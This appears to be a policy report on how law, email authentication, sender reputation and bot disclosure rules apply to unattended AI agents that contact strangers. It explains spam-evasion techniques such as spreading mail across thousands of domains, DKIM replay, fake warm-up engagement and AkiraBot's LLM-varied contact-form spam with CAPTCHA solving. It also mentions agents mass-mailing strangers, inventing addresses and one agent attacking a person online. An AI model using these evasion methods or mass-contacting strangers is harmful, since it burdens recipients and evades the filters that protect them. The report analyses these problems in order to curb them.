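American law is much stricter about phone calls than about email. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) requires consent for most calls to mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", whether or not they are selling anything. It also restricts such calls to home lines. A recipient can sue for $500 per call, or for their actual loss if greater, and a court can triple the award if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. An agent that phoned 1,000 mobile numbers without consent could cost its operator $500,000, or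 $1.5 million if the court tripled the award. Recipients of the same pitch by email could not sue under CAN-SPAM. The TCPA's consent rule does not cover calls to ordinary office landlines, so the operator's liability would depend on how many of the published work numbers were mobiles.

On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out that such voices are legal in robocalls under the same restrictions as recordings, although the FCC described the ruling as making them illegal in the heading of its own announcement (2024). A telemarketer needs the recipient's prior written consent. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), consent is still required when a live person on the call controls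 the artificial voice.

The ruling now carries less weight in court. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute over unsolicited faxes, the Supreme Court decided that federal trial judges hearing such lawsuits must interpret the Act themselves, giving the FCC's reading appropriate respect but not being bound by it. A defendant could argue that Congress was worried about recordings that talk over people, and that an agent which listens and answers is different. This argument is weak, because a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The requirement for written consent is more vulnerable, because it comes from the FCC's regulations, while the Act requires only "prior express consent".

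The law is less clear for text messages. They use no voice, and the Act's separate restriction on automatic diallers covers only equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, as the Supreme Court held in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), so it doesn't cover an agent that looks up one person's number and texts it. That mostly leaves the national Do Not Call Registry, whose rules allow a lawsuit only after more than one call within twelve months by or for the same entity. If forty operators' agents each text someone once, that person may have no claim against any of them. Since *McLaughlin*, trial judges have also disagreed about whether a text is a "call" for this purpose.

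In August 2024 the FCC proposed a definition of an AI-generated call and rules requiring callers to disclose the use of AI, but it had not adopted them by late 2025. Until it does, callers who use AI have the same duties as callers who play a recorded message.

### The New Hampshire robocalls

The FCC issued its ruling shortly after thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The calls went out on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. They played a fixed recording, so no unattended agent was involved, but the case shows which of the parties behind a synthetic voice the authorities could hold accountable.

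Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. In September 2024 the FCC fined him $6 million for false caller ID, because the calls displayed the number of a former state Democratic Party chair. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

The carrier, Lingo Telecom, had put the calls onto the network and vouched for their caller ID. In August 2024 it agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first proposed, and to check its customers and their numbers more carefully. If a fine goes unpaid, the FCC has to rely on the Justice Department to sue for it. A carrier that needs the FCC's goodwill to stay in business has a stronger reason to settle than an individual does.

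### Senders who ignore the rules

One objection to consent rules is that they restrain only people who obey the law or whom a regulator can reach, and Canada's figures support it. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Canadians made 189,908 reports to the national spam centre. Among people who used the detailed complaint form, 93% cited lack of consent. The CRTC's *Enforcing Canada’s Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL)* (2026) lists 96 demands for documents, 11 warning or information letters and no penalties for the same period. That is about one letter for every 17,000 reports, although many reports may concern the same sender.

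Penalties have also been small compared with the maximum. The CRTC's *Enforcement Highlights* (2024) puts the total issued between 2014 and March 2024 at just over C$3.2 million, less than a third of what a business could owe for one violation. The CRTC cut Blackstone's penalty from C$640,000 to C$50,000, about 13 cents an email, partly because the purpose was to secure compliance, not to put the company out of business. The CRTC now says it intends to take stronger measures, including penalties, when appropriate.

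Britain fines more readily but has trouble collecting. In October 2025 the ICO fined a sole trader £200,000 for nearly a million spam texts, or about 20 pence per text. In January 2026 it fined two companies a total of £225,000. A court has ordered one of them, ZMLUK, to be wound up at the ICO's request. The ICO warns that recovering money through insolvency can take several years. It also lists 25 disqualifications of company directors, mostly after PECR fines, lasting from three and a half to twelve years. Disqualification makes it harder for directors to abandon a fined company and start another, but an operator can run an agent without a company.

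These figures leave out the emails that businesses never sent because they lacked consent, so they do not prove that the rules are useless. Warning letters may also work well on established firms. In November 2024 the CRTC reviewed about 25 companies with unusually many complaints and wrote to those it suspected of violations, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada's anti-spam legislation Performance Measurement Report 2024-2025* (2025). Such letters would suit an agent host such as PawLogic, but nobody could have addressed one to Tenner's operator.

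CASL covers an email sent from abroad if someone opens it on a computer in Canada, and the CRTC has cooperation agreements with regulators in the United States, Britain, Australia and elsewhere. But these agreements do not make it worthwhile to pursue a foreign sender over ten emails.

Regulators have more to gain from pursuing the companies that senders depend on. Canada's ban on aiding violations already allows this, and the CRTC has warned domain registrars that they can be liable if their negligence helps phishing. The CRTC could apply the same reasoning to an agent host that keeps supplying mailboxes after complaints about unlawful pitches.

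## Authenticating the sender

Before a regulator can pursue an agent host over an email, it has to know that the email came from that host. Mail between organisations still travels by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, which dates from 1982. Each message has one return address on the "envelope", where failure notices go, and another in the "From" line that the recipient sees. The original protocol required no proof of either, so any computer could connect to a university's mail server and deliver a message that appeared to come from the university's president.

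Engineers have since added three checks, called SPF, DKIM and DMARC. All three use the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names. Normally, only someone who controls a domain can publish records for it there, so a receiving server can check a message against the owner's records.

### One message through three checks

Suppose an agent called Robin runs on an invented host, agenthost.example, and emails a professor to offer a fact-check. The host's server has the internet address 192.0.2.25. The message includes these details, with the long codes shortened:

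```
Envelope sender:  bounces@mail.agenthost.example
From:             Robin <robin@agenthost.example>
DKIM-Signature:   v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=agenthost.example; s=key1;
                  h=from:to:subject:date; bh=Xk3v...; b=Qm7R...
```

The host has published three records in DNS:

```
mail.agenthost.example
    v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.25 -all
key1._domainkey.agenthost.example
    v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIB...
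_dmarc.agenthost.example
    v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@agenthost.example
```

SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, checks whether a server may send mail for a domain. The university's server takes the domain from the envelope address and looks up the first record. The record permits one internet address, and "-all" rules out every other. The connection came from the permitted address, so the message passes.

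DKIM, or DomainKeys Identified Mail, adds a digital signature to a message. Before sending the message, the host's server used the body to compute a hash, a short code that changes if the text does. It then used a private key to sign that hash together with the header lines listed after "h=". The university's server finds the matching public key in the second record and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, somebody with access to the private key signed the message, and nobody has changed the body or the listed lines since.

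SPF and DKIM do not protect the From line by themselves. A forger could pass both checks with their own domain and still show the professor Robin's address. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets a rule to prevent this. A message passes only if SPF or DKIM has succeeded for a domain that matches the one in the From line. By default, two domains match if they belong to the same organisation's domain, as mail.agenthost.example and agenthost.example do. A domain owner can require identical domains instead, in which case only the DKIM result would count for Robin's message.

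The forger's message fails DMARC because neither of its passes is for the host's domain. The "p=reject" in the third record means the owner considers such mail invalid. Owners can also choose "quarantine", for mail they consider suspicious, or "none". The policy is only a preference, because the standard forbids receiving servers to reject a message solely on the basis of a "reject" policy. Servers with no other evidence must treat the message as suspicious instead. The "rua" entry gives an address for regular reports on mail that uses the domain, so the host can find out if somebody is forging its mail.

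### Forwarding, replay and DKIM's successor

DMARC first appeared in 2015 as an informational document. In May 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued a revised version as a proposed standard. The basic comparison is the same, but receiving servers now work out which organisation a domain belongs to by searching upwards through DNS instead of relying on a separate public list. The working group discussed dropping SPF from DMARC but could not agree.

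Forwarding is still a problem. If the professor's old university forwards Robin's email, SPF will usually fail because the message now arrives from the old university's server. The DKIM signature normally survives forwarding, but not if a mailing list adds a footer to the text. Herr and Levine therefore advise against a "reject" policy for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. That advice could apply to an agent host, since its agents might well join a mailing list.

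A DKIM signature also doesn't cover the envelope recipient, so a spammer could get an agent on a reputable host to email them an advert, then resend the signed copy to a million people from other servers. Every copy could pass DKIM and DMARC under the host's domain, even though the host sent only one.

The proposed successor, DKIM2, is designed to detect this. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) describes a version in which each organisation that passes a message on adds a signature recording the envelope's sender and recipients. A receiving server can then check whether the message was meant for the address it has reached. A mailing list that edits a message has to record its changes so that the server can undo them and check the original signature. Signers can also ask to be told if the recipient considers a message spam, which would give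 an agent host another way to learn about complaints.

DKIM2 is not ready for use. Its latest draft dates from 1 November 2026, although the working group had aimed to submit all its documents for approval by the end of 2025, according to CaptainDNS's *DKIM2*. PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* reported in August that no major mailbox provider supported it. The IETF is retiring ARC, an earlier experimental fix for forwarding. In April it made this the sole task of its DMARC group, according to Azad (2026), in *DKIM2 (draft-ietf-dkim-dkim2-spec-01)*.

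### What a pass proves

A DMARC pass means that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain for that message and has therefore taken responsibility for it. Herr and Levine stress that a pass implies nothing about the quality of the message or the character of the owner.

The checks also apply only to the domain, not to the part of the address before the @ sign or the displayed name. The professor's mail server can confirm agenthost.example but not "Robin". A host could send an email under an invented name such as "Leo Ashford" and it would still pass. An email would also pass if it came from a domain one letter different from a well-known company's, provided the sender had registered that domain.

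A domain does not necessarily identify a person. Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, often keep their customers' details out of the public directory. A signature also does not show that anyone approved the message, because the host's server signs outgoing mail automatically, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

### A webmail account, a shared domain and a private server

Where an agent gets its mailbox determines whose domain passes the checks. If it uses a free Gmail account, the domain is Google's. The pass shows that the message came through Google, which may have a phone number and sign-in history for the account. The recipient sees only the address and whatever name the account's creator typed. Blocking all of Gmail is rarely practical, so a recipient has to block a fleet with a thousand accounts one address at a time, unless Google notices that the accounts are connected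 and closes them.

A shared domain makes an agent host's messages easier to stop. If all iLands agents write from one domain, a recipient can block them all with a single filter. But an authentication pass identifies only PawLogic, not the user behind a particular agent, and one careless user can damage the reputation of everyone else's mail.

A host could give each user a subdomain, such as user412.agenthost.example. Mailbox providers could then judge each user's mail separately without learning the user's name. But the host would have to be careful about who controls the DNS records, because under the default matching rule, a user who could publish an SPF record for a subdomain could send mail that passed as coming from the host's main domain. Herr and Levine recommend that domain owners at risk of this require the domains to match exactly.

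An operator with a private server and domain can publish all three records in an afternoon, or have the agent do it. The agent's mail can then pass the same checks as a bank's, although nobody may have heard of the domain. The AI Village's domain led to the project's website, but the same records would have worked just as well on a domain with no website. Domains cost around $10 a year, so an operator could give each of a thousand agents its own for about $10,000 a year, and authentication alone would not reveal that the agents had the same operator.

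Running a server does require some cooperation from the company that supplies its internet address. Many mail servers look up the sender's address in DNS to see whether it has a name, a check called reverse DNS, and only the address's owner or someone it authorises can publish that name. Tenner's one refused message failed this check, according to the email that Schneier published, while Google and Proton Mail accepted mail from the same server. From November 2026, Spamhaus, which publishes widely used blocklists, will gradually start requiring every sending address to have a name that leads back to it, according to its *Sender Guidelines*. An agent on a rented server will therefore need a supplier that lets customers set this name. Many already do, but the name doesn't have to identify the customer.

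### Less forged mail, but not necessarily less spam

Authentication has spread quickly where a large mailbox provider has required it. In February 2024, Google began requiring bulk senders to Gmail to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and asked smaller senders to use SPF or DKIM. It later reported that Gmail users had received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%.

That figure measures compliance, not how much unwanted mail people received. A company that sent a million unwanted adverts before the rules and another million afterwards contributed to the fall if it added valid signatures. The checks are meant to prevent impersonation, and the rules probably did make well-known domains harder to impersonate.

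Spammers have never had much trouble passing authentication checks. In 2004, soon after SPF appeared, the security company CipherTrust found that more spam than legitimate mail passed the check, because spammers had quickly published records for their own domains. Cloudflare, which sells email filtering, reported in 2023 that 89% of the unwanted messages it detected had passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC. This probably overstates how many would pass DMARC, because a forger can pass SPF or DKIM with an unrelated domain. Even so, a mailbox provider that delivered everything with a valid signature would deliver a lot of spam.

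The checks don't block honest agents. An iLands agent doesn't need to forge anything to send a pitch, because the pitch comes from the host's own domain and the host wants it to arrive.

### Signed requests on the web

An agent that posts on a website sends web requests instead of email, and sites have also struggled to tell where these requests come from. Fortune (2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026 by Cloudflare's count, although no company can see the whole web. A site can read the "user agent", a line of text in which a program describes itself, but any program can copy another's. The site can also check the internet address a request came from, but cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers.

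Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard described in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), would let automated visitors sign their requests, much as mail servers sign email with DKIM. A service publishes its public keys at a web address and signs each request with the matching private key. The request carries three extra lines: the signature, a list of what it covers and when it expires, and the address of the keys. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature and can store the keys for later visits. It can then limit or block that service, even if the service changes its internet address.

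The signature may cover only the name of the website being visited and the address of the keys, not the page or any text the agent submits. Anyone who obtained such a signature could reuse it on the same site until it expired, so Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. To protect the text, a service has to add a hash of it and sign that too. In a dispute over a post like MJ Rathbun's, a signature without the hash would prove that a service had signed a request to the site, but not what the post said.

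Meunier and Major write that a valid signature also does not establish who runs an agent or whether the agent is harmless, and that nothing stops a service from abandoning one address and starting again with another. To protect privacy, they suggest keys that represent a company or a role instead of a named individual. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* uses the term "signed agents" for agents that members of the public direct but whose requests are signed by the platform. A website can identify the platform but has to ask it which user was responsible, as with an agent host's shared email domain.

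Tenner complained in its email to Schneier that websites blocked it the same way whether or not it declared itself a bot. Signing would partly address this, because an honest agent could build up a record with a site by signing every visit. The site could still refuse it, and a new agent would start with no record.

Few agents signed their requests at the start of 2026. Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the 30 products they studied, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, did so, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. The security company CHEQ reports that Shopify announced request signing in May and that Google began signing in June. Cloudflare and its competitor Akamai check signatures for the websites they protect. Akamai lets each customer decide whether to allow, delay, challenge or block a verified bot.

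The guide *web-bot-auth* gives 30 April 2026 as the working group's deadline for submitting finished specifications, but the proposal did not become an official working-group draft until 1 September. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* warns that Google signs only some of its agents' requests and advises websites to keep checking internet addresses as well.

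## Sender reputation, complaints and volume limits

Once a mailbox provider has authenticated a domain, it can score the sender's reputation by how people reacted to earlier mail, and that reputation largely determines whether an agent's pitch reaches the inbox. The provider can do this without knowing who the operator is, and scoring each additional message takes almost no extra work. But it needs enough mail from the same source to judge that source, and an operator can spread a fleet's mail across so many sources that none of them sends enough.

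### How providers score a sender

Google grades the sending reputation of domains and IP addresses on a four-level scale from "Bad" to "High". According to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, a domain graded "Bad" has regularly sent a lot of spam, and nearly all its mail is rejected or put in the spam folder. Email providers keep their exact reputation formulas private but describe the inputs.

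The most direct evidence is a complaint, which a Gmail user makes by marking a message as spam. Google calculates a sender's spam rate by dividing complaints by the number of messages that reached the inboxes of "engaged" recipients, presumably people who actively use their accounts. If a host sends 10,000 messages to engaged recipients, Gmail files 4,000 as spam and 12 people complain about the other 6,000, the rate is 0.2%. A very low rate can be a bad sign, because people don't complain about messages they never see. Unlike the spam rate, Google's grades also count the mail that its filters caught.

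Bounces, which are messages returned because the address doesn't work, suggest that the sender is guessing addresses or using an old list. The AI Village agents that made up addresses for charities and journalists would have had a high bounce rate. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* requires senders to stop mailing an address after several failures. It also forbids them to probe Microsoft's servers for valid addresses without sending any mail.

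Decoy addresses, or spam traps, are email addresses that belong to nobody. Blocklist companies and mailbox providers plant some on web pages to catch programs that collect addresses, and take over others that their owners abandoned years ago. Nobody can have agreed to receive mail at a decoy, so a message to one is strong evidence that the sender harvested, bought or guessed the address. Spamhaus says hitting decoys is one of the fastest ways onto its blocklists. Microsoft showed senders how many decoys they had hit until 22 July 2026, according to Warmforge, which sells tools for improving delivery. A spammer could have used those counts to find the decoys by mailing half a list at a time. Decoys may catch fewer AI agents than older harvesting programs, because an agent that researches a particular professor has little reason to write to an address with no person attached.

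Google's *Email sender guidelines* advises senders to start with a few messages to people who want them and increase the volume slowly, because a sudden jump from a domain with little history can damage its reputation. Mail from someone in the recipient's contacts is also less likely to go to spam. An agent emailing strangers from a new domain has no sending history and isn't in their contacts.

Receiving servers can also check blocklists, which pool evidence from many networks. When a message arrives from 192.0.2.25, the server reverses the four numbers, appends the blocklist's domain and looks up the resulting name in DNS. If the lookup returns a result, the address is on the list, and the server can refuse the message or screen it more strictly. Twilio's *blocklist provider insights* calls Spamhaus the industry's leading blocklist and warns that its listings can affect delivery to Yahoo,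 AOL and Microsoft.

### What Google, Yahoo and Microsoft require

The three largest providers of personal mailboxes have turned parts of this scoring into published rules. Google's rules are strictest for bulk senders, which its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines as those that send about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts mail from a primary domain and its subdomains together. A domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently.

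Besides the authentication that Google has required since 2024, every sender to Gmail must keep its spam rate below 0.3%. Google advises bulk senders to stay below 0.1%, because delivery already suffers above that. Bulk senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click.

| Provider | Who is a bulk sender | Complaint limit | Unsubscribing from marketing mail | Consequences |
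|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A domain sending about 5,000 a day to personal Gmail accounts | Below 0.1% advised; never 0.3% | One click, honoured within 48 hours | Rejection or spam folder for technical faults; no help with delivery if complaints are too high |
| Yahoo | A domain sending a "significant volume" | 0.3% | One click, honoured within two days | Spam folder or rejection |
| Microsoft | A domain sending more than 5,000 a day to Outlook.com accounts | No percentage in its sender policies | Easy to find and use | Junk folder, then possible rejection |

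Yahoo's *FAQs* say the company will not specify what volume counts as significant, so the figure of 5,000 that people often attribute to Yahoo is not its own. The 0.3% limit in the table comes from Egressif, an email vendor that checked Yahoo's requirements in June 2026.

Google and Microsoft have both moved from filing bulk mail that fails their requirements as spam towards refusing it. Google began to step up temporary and permanent rejections in November 2025. Microsoft's rule took effect on 5 May 2025, and its *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains the error rejected senders receive. In March 2026 a contractor for a public service complained on Microsoft's forum that about a quarter of the 20,000 to 25,000 notices the service sent each day were bouncing with this error (kho_dxc, 2026, *Failed to send emails to outlook/hotmail recipients, returns error 550 5.7.515*). The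 mail failed DKIM, an authentication check, and the service's equipment could not support the fix. An agent host with modern software would pass this check even if its mail were unwelcome.

Complaints have a less drastic effect than technical faults. When a domain's complaint rate exceeds 0.3%, Google's filters send more of its mail to spam, and Google withdraws its help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. Google doesn't automatically reject the domain's mail.

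These rules cover only mail sent to personal accounts. Google's exclude Google Workspace, the paid version used by employers and universities, and Microsoft's apply only to its consumer services. The rules therefore didn't cover most of the mail that iLands agents sent to professors and journalists at work. Workplace mail systems still filter spam and can use the same blocklists, but an agent host that wrote only to work addresses could break the bulk-sender rules without consequence.

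### A fleet on one domain or on thousands

Suppose 27,000 agents each send one email a day from a single domain. iLands had about that many agents in September 2026, but the sending rate is invented. If a third of the emails go to personal Gmail accounts, Gmail receives 9,000 a day, which makes the host a bulk sender from the first day even though each agent has written to only one person. If all 9,000 reach the inboxes of engaged users, nine complaints put the host's complaint rate at 0.1% and 27 put it at 0.3%. Twenty-seven complaints can therefore damage delivery for all 27,000 agents, so the host has a strong reason to find out what caused them.

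If each agent had its own domain, Gmail would get one message from each domain every three days, far below the threshold. At about $10 each, the domains would cost $270,000 a year. A host that only wanted to stay below the threshold could do so much more cheaply by dividing the fleet among three domains, each sending Gmail 3,000 messages a day.

Avoiding the threshold gains a sender little, since a competent host can meet the extra requirements anyway. Using thousands of domains helps more, because a provider can learn very little about each one. To be 95% confident that a sender's true complaint rate is below 0.3%, a provider would need to see about 1,000 messages in a row without a complaint. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of seeing no complaints in *n* messages is 0.997<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 1,000. An agent that sends Gmail one message every three days would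 take more than eight years to send that many. After a month and ten messages without a complaint, the provider could be 95% confident only that the agent's true rate was below 26%.

Google also withholds some data on days when a sender's volume is low, to protect users' privacy. Microsoft's *google postmaster* reports that reputation data appears for senders with more than about 100 Gmail messages a day. Even a well-intentioned host with 27,000 domains might therefore see no complaint figures for any of them.

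Legitimate marketing companies advise customers to spread their mail across addresses or domains. Saleshandy, which sells software for emailing strangers, recommends using five to ten addresses on a domain so that a problem with one address does less harm to the others. Google counts mail by domain, so adding addresses doesn't lower the total it counts, but sending from another domain does. In *Spamhaus blocklist listings*, the email service Customer.io tells customers whose domain is on a Spamhaus list that they can send from another domain while they fix the problem, but warns against moving all their mail to it at once.

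Providers respond by looking for features that the domains share. Gmail limits sending by IP address as well as by domain, and when an address reaches its limit, every domain using it has to stop. A fleet with 27,000 domains behind one server would still count as one sender under the IP limit. Yahoo also considers the reputation of the links in a message and of the wider network it came from. A provider could look for other similarities, such as domains registered on the same day and set up in the same way.

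An operator can avoid some of these links by renting addresses from several companies or by sending through a large mail service, whose servers a provider can't block without losing a lot of wanted mail. Limits on new domains don't help much either, because they restrict sudden growth in volume, and a domain that sends one email a day never grows. A provider could distrust every domain without a long history, but that would also block new businesses and people who have just set up their own mail.

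### Reputation built on fake engagement

An operator can also try to fake a good sending history. Warmforge and its competitors sell "warm-up", in which a new mailbox exchanges messages with a pool of other mailboxes before it contacts any real prospects. Software opens the messages, replies to some and moves others out of the spam folder. The new sender then looks, to a simple filter, like one whose mail many people want.

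Providers don't publish how they detect senders who use idle accounts to dilute complaints, but Google gives some indication. It counts only engaged recipients in its spam rate, and says it also considers active users and suspicious email behaviour when judging spam. A pool of idle accounts therefore may not dilute complaints from real people.

The provider also runs many of the mailboxes in the pool and can see their other activity. Accounts that open almost everything, answer strangers at all hours and correspond mostly with one another stand out from ordinary users. A sender stands out even more if accounts in the pool respond well to its mail while other recipients respond badly. Social networks have had a similar problem with fake accounts, and in 2014 researchers working with Facebook described SynchroTrap, a system that finds groups of accounts that repeatedly do the same things at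 about the same times.

Agents will make faked engagement harder to detect, because they can hold varied conversations and use a mailbox much as a person would. They can also produce misleading engagement without anyone intending to cheat. The AI Village agents thanked one another as well as strangers, and a provider that treated those exchanges as evidence of human interest would have been wrong. Discounting replies between accounts on the same host is sensible, but it doesn't help when an operator uses several hosts.

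### AkiraBot and messages without copies

Spam filters have long relied on the fact that spammers send the same text to many people. A filter can reduce each message to a short fingerprint that stays the same if only a name or a few words change, then count how many mailboxes have received a message with that fingerprint. A fingerprint that turns up in 10,000 mailboxes within an hour belongs to a bulk mailing. If one recipient complains, the filter can remove the other 9,999 copies.

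A language model can make each message different enough to have its own fingerprint. AkiraBot, a program for advertising on other people's websites, used one this way. SentinelOne's *AkiraBot* reports that the program targeted more than 420,000 websites, mostly belonging to small and medium-sized businesses. Logs from January 2025 recorded more than 80,000 successes and 11,000 failures. The messages promoted a service that was supposed to raise a site's position in search results, which cost about $30 a month and which 404 Media called a scam.

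AkiraBot first copied text from the target's website and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a rough template and instructions to write a marketing message. The message included a brief description of the business, so it looked as though someone had read the site. AkiraBot then posted it through the site's contact form or chat window. It disguised its browser as an ordinary visitor's and used paid services to solve CAPTCHAs. It also sent its traffic through rented internet addresses, which made the visits harder to link to one another.

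AkiraBot was only partly unattended, because its operator chose the targets and supplied the template that the model filled in. But it shows how little a spammer needs to spend on tailoring each message. Messages sent through contact forms also avoid the usual sender checks, because the website itself normally emails them to its owner. SPF and DKIM then authenticate the website's own mail system and provide no information about the bot.

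SentinelOne concluded that the domains advertised in the messages were the easiest thing left to block. It published 34 of them, but the program switched between domains to make blocking harder. An advertiser needs somewhere for customers to reach it, whereas an agent like Christopher can make its offer without a link and wait for a reply. That leaves a filter with only the sender's domain and the meaning of the text. A filter that uses a language model could detect that forty differently worded emails all offer fact-checking for a small fee, but it would also catch some human freelancers offering the same service.

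AkiraBot's operator left better evidence with its suppliers. Every version of the bot used the same login for the rented addresses and one of two OpenAI keys, which identify the customer making a request. The 80,000 website owners received messages that looked unrelated but came from one or two OpenAI accounts. After SentinelOne shared its findings, OpenAI disabled the key and said it would disable anything else connected with that key.

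### One refusal for forty agents

Complaints can help a filter, but most people want the messages to stop. Google's one-click rule makes a single refusal very easy. The sender adds two lines to the message's hidden header, one with a web address and the other indicating that a single request to that address is enough to unsubscribe. When the recipient clicks "unsubscribe" beside the sender's name, Gmail sends the request, so the recipient doesn't have to open a page or explain anything. Gmail shows this button only if the message passes its checks, which take account of recipients' spam reports, so the people bothered by the worst senders may not see it.

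Clicking unsubscribe removes a person only from the mailing list associated with that message, and the sender decides what counts as a list. Google's rule allows a host with forty agents to use one list for all of them or a separate list for each. With separate lists, a professor who hears from every agent has to click forty times instead of once. The rule also covers only marketing mail, so it would not have required an unsubscribe button on the AI Village's thank-you notes.

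The two-day deadline is much better for recipients than the ten business days American law allows, but it is still slow for a fleet of agents. At the rate Jeff Sebo was getting iLands emails, about eleven more could have arrived before the deadline. A host can avoid this delay by keeping a shared suppression list and checking it immediately before sending each message.

The host should add to such a list anyone who unsubscribes, anyone who replies "no" to an agent, any address that bounces, and anyone who complains, if it can identify them. Yahoo will send a registered sender a copy of each message that a user marks as spam, so the host can identify the recipient, but Google gives senders only complaint totals. Customer.io explains in *Google Postmaster Tools* that it automatically stops mail to people whose complaints reach it, but that it can't see complaints from Gmail. A Gmail user who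 marks one agent's email as spam may therefore keep getting mail from other agents on the same host, even if Gmail puts those messages in the spam folder.

Software for this already exists. Resend, for example, sends email for developers and automatically skips addresses that have bounced or whose owners have complained. An agent host has to make sure that one list of these addresses covers all its users. A separate list for each customer suits ordinary businesses, but here it would force the professor to refuse each operator separately.

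A suppression list only blocks messages after someone has refused, and by then several agents may have written. To prevent this, the host also needs a record of whom its agents have approached. Before an agent writes to a stranger, the host would check the record and hold the message back if another agent had contacted the same person recently. A limit of one new approach per person per week would reduce the forty pitches the professor could expect from a thousand agents to one.

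The host would have to decide which of the forty agents got to write. Letting the first one through is simple, but a careless pitch could then keep out a useful one. That would be a real loss to the other operators, but a small one compared with the professor's loss from sorting through forty messages. Tang promised to look at this kind of control for iLands, whose unsubscribe link helps only people who have already received an email.

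Neither record reaches an agent on another host, or one that runs on a laptop, as Kudzu does. Hosts could pool their lists, but a list of people who want no mail is also a list of working addresses, a problem that led the FTC to oppose a national registry in 2004. Exchanging hashes instead of addresses would not fully solve this, because a spammer could hash millions of likely addresses and see which ones matched. A shared service that let approved hosts check one address at a time would leak less, if it limited how many checks each host could make.

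### Blocklists and innocent customers

Reputation systems rate domains and internet addresses, which many customers may share, so a blocklist can disrupt mail from people who have done nothing wrong. On 1 December 2026 the French cloud company Scaleway reported that Spamhaus listings were disrupting mail from its web-hosting services (notice reproduced in outages.live, *Email deliverability degradation due to Spamhaus SBL listings*, 2026). Spamhaus had listed several ranges of Scaleway's addresses. Touil (2026), in *Scaleway Hosting Email Hit by Spamhaus SBL Listings*, adds that the customers affected included some with dedicated addresses. A dedicated address normally protects a customer from the effects of other customers' bad behaviour, but not when the listing covers the whole range.

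Mailbox providers can do similar damage with their own filters. Microsoft temporarily limited how fast it accepted mail from Scaleway's customers, a problem Scaleway marked as resolved on 10 April 2026, according to Pingoru (2026). In August, a Microsoft block on some of Twilio's addresses stopped mail from several of its customers. When the block eased, Twilio told customers who were still affected to ask Microsoft to remove it (*Widespread Microsoft 365 IP Block Causing Delivery Failures for Multiple Users*, 2026). A small business affected by such a block may lose orders without knowing why, and it has no contract with the blocklist or mailbox provider responsible.

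The usual defence of shared blame is that it makes hosts police their customers, and there is good evidence that it does. Google tells email services that they are responsible for what their clients send and should immediately remove any client that sends spam. Scaleway's *Protecting your domain's reputation with progressive emailing* (2023) says the company limits mail from some customers, such as those with newly bought domains, partly to protect its own service. Adobe's *Top Blocklists* says its staff watch for Spamhaus listings and alert the customer concerned. None of these companies has to wait for a court or regulator to identify the customer causing trouble.

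How much pressure a blocklist puts on senders depends on how many receivers use it. In 2021 a smaller blocklist, UCEPROTECT, listed Scaleway's entire network and refused to make an exception. Scaleway concluded that hardly anyone used the list and that the listing had little or no effect on mail, so it changed nothing (*UCEPROTECT ASN Blacklist*, 2021). Receivers have a reason to stop using a blocklist that lists too many innocent senders. This gives some protection against blocklist abuse, but it does little for a business listed by mistake on a popular blocklist.

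Shared blame is easier to justify for an agent host than for a cloud company that rents out servers and may know little about what its customers send. An agent host's own system often writes the emails, and the host can stop the agents responsible before anyone else suffers. Giving each user a subdomain would also protect careful users, because Google rates the reputation of each exact domain separately, though it counts all the subdomains together when deciding whether the host is a bulk sender. A blocklist could start with the subdomain that sent the unwanted mail and list the whole host only if the host did nothing about it.

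## Laws that require bots to identify themselves

Bot disclosure laws require someone to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Mailbox providers use authentication and reputation scores to decide whether to deliver a message, but these don't show the recipient whether a person or a program wrote it. Legislators mostly had in mind chatbots on a company's own website, where the customer starts the conversation. Only some of the laws clearly cover an unattended agent that starts the conversation itself.

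### California's 2019 bot law

California's law took effect on 1 July 2019 and was the first of its kind in the United States, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). The law defines a bot as an automated online account where substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. An agent with its own GitHub account fits this definition. An agent that sends a few messages a week from its operator's inbox may not, because the operator still takes most of the actions in that account.

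The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits some deceptive uses of bots to communicate online with people in California. A person breaks the law if they intend to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity so as to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

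These conditions exclude much of what agents do. The AI Village's thank-you emails sold nothing and sought no votes, so Sage could have signed them with a human name without breaking this law. For the same reason, the law would not have required MJ Rathbun to identify itself as a bot when it attacked Scott Shambaugh.

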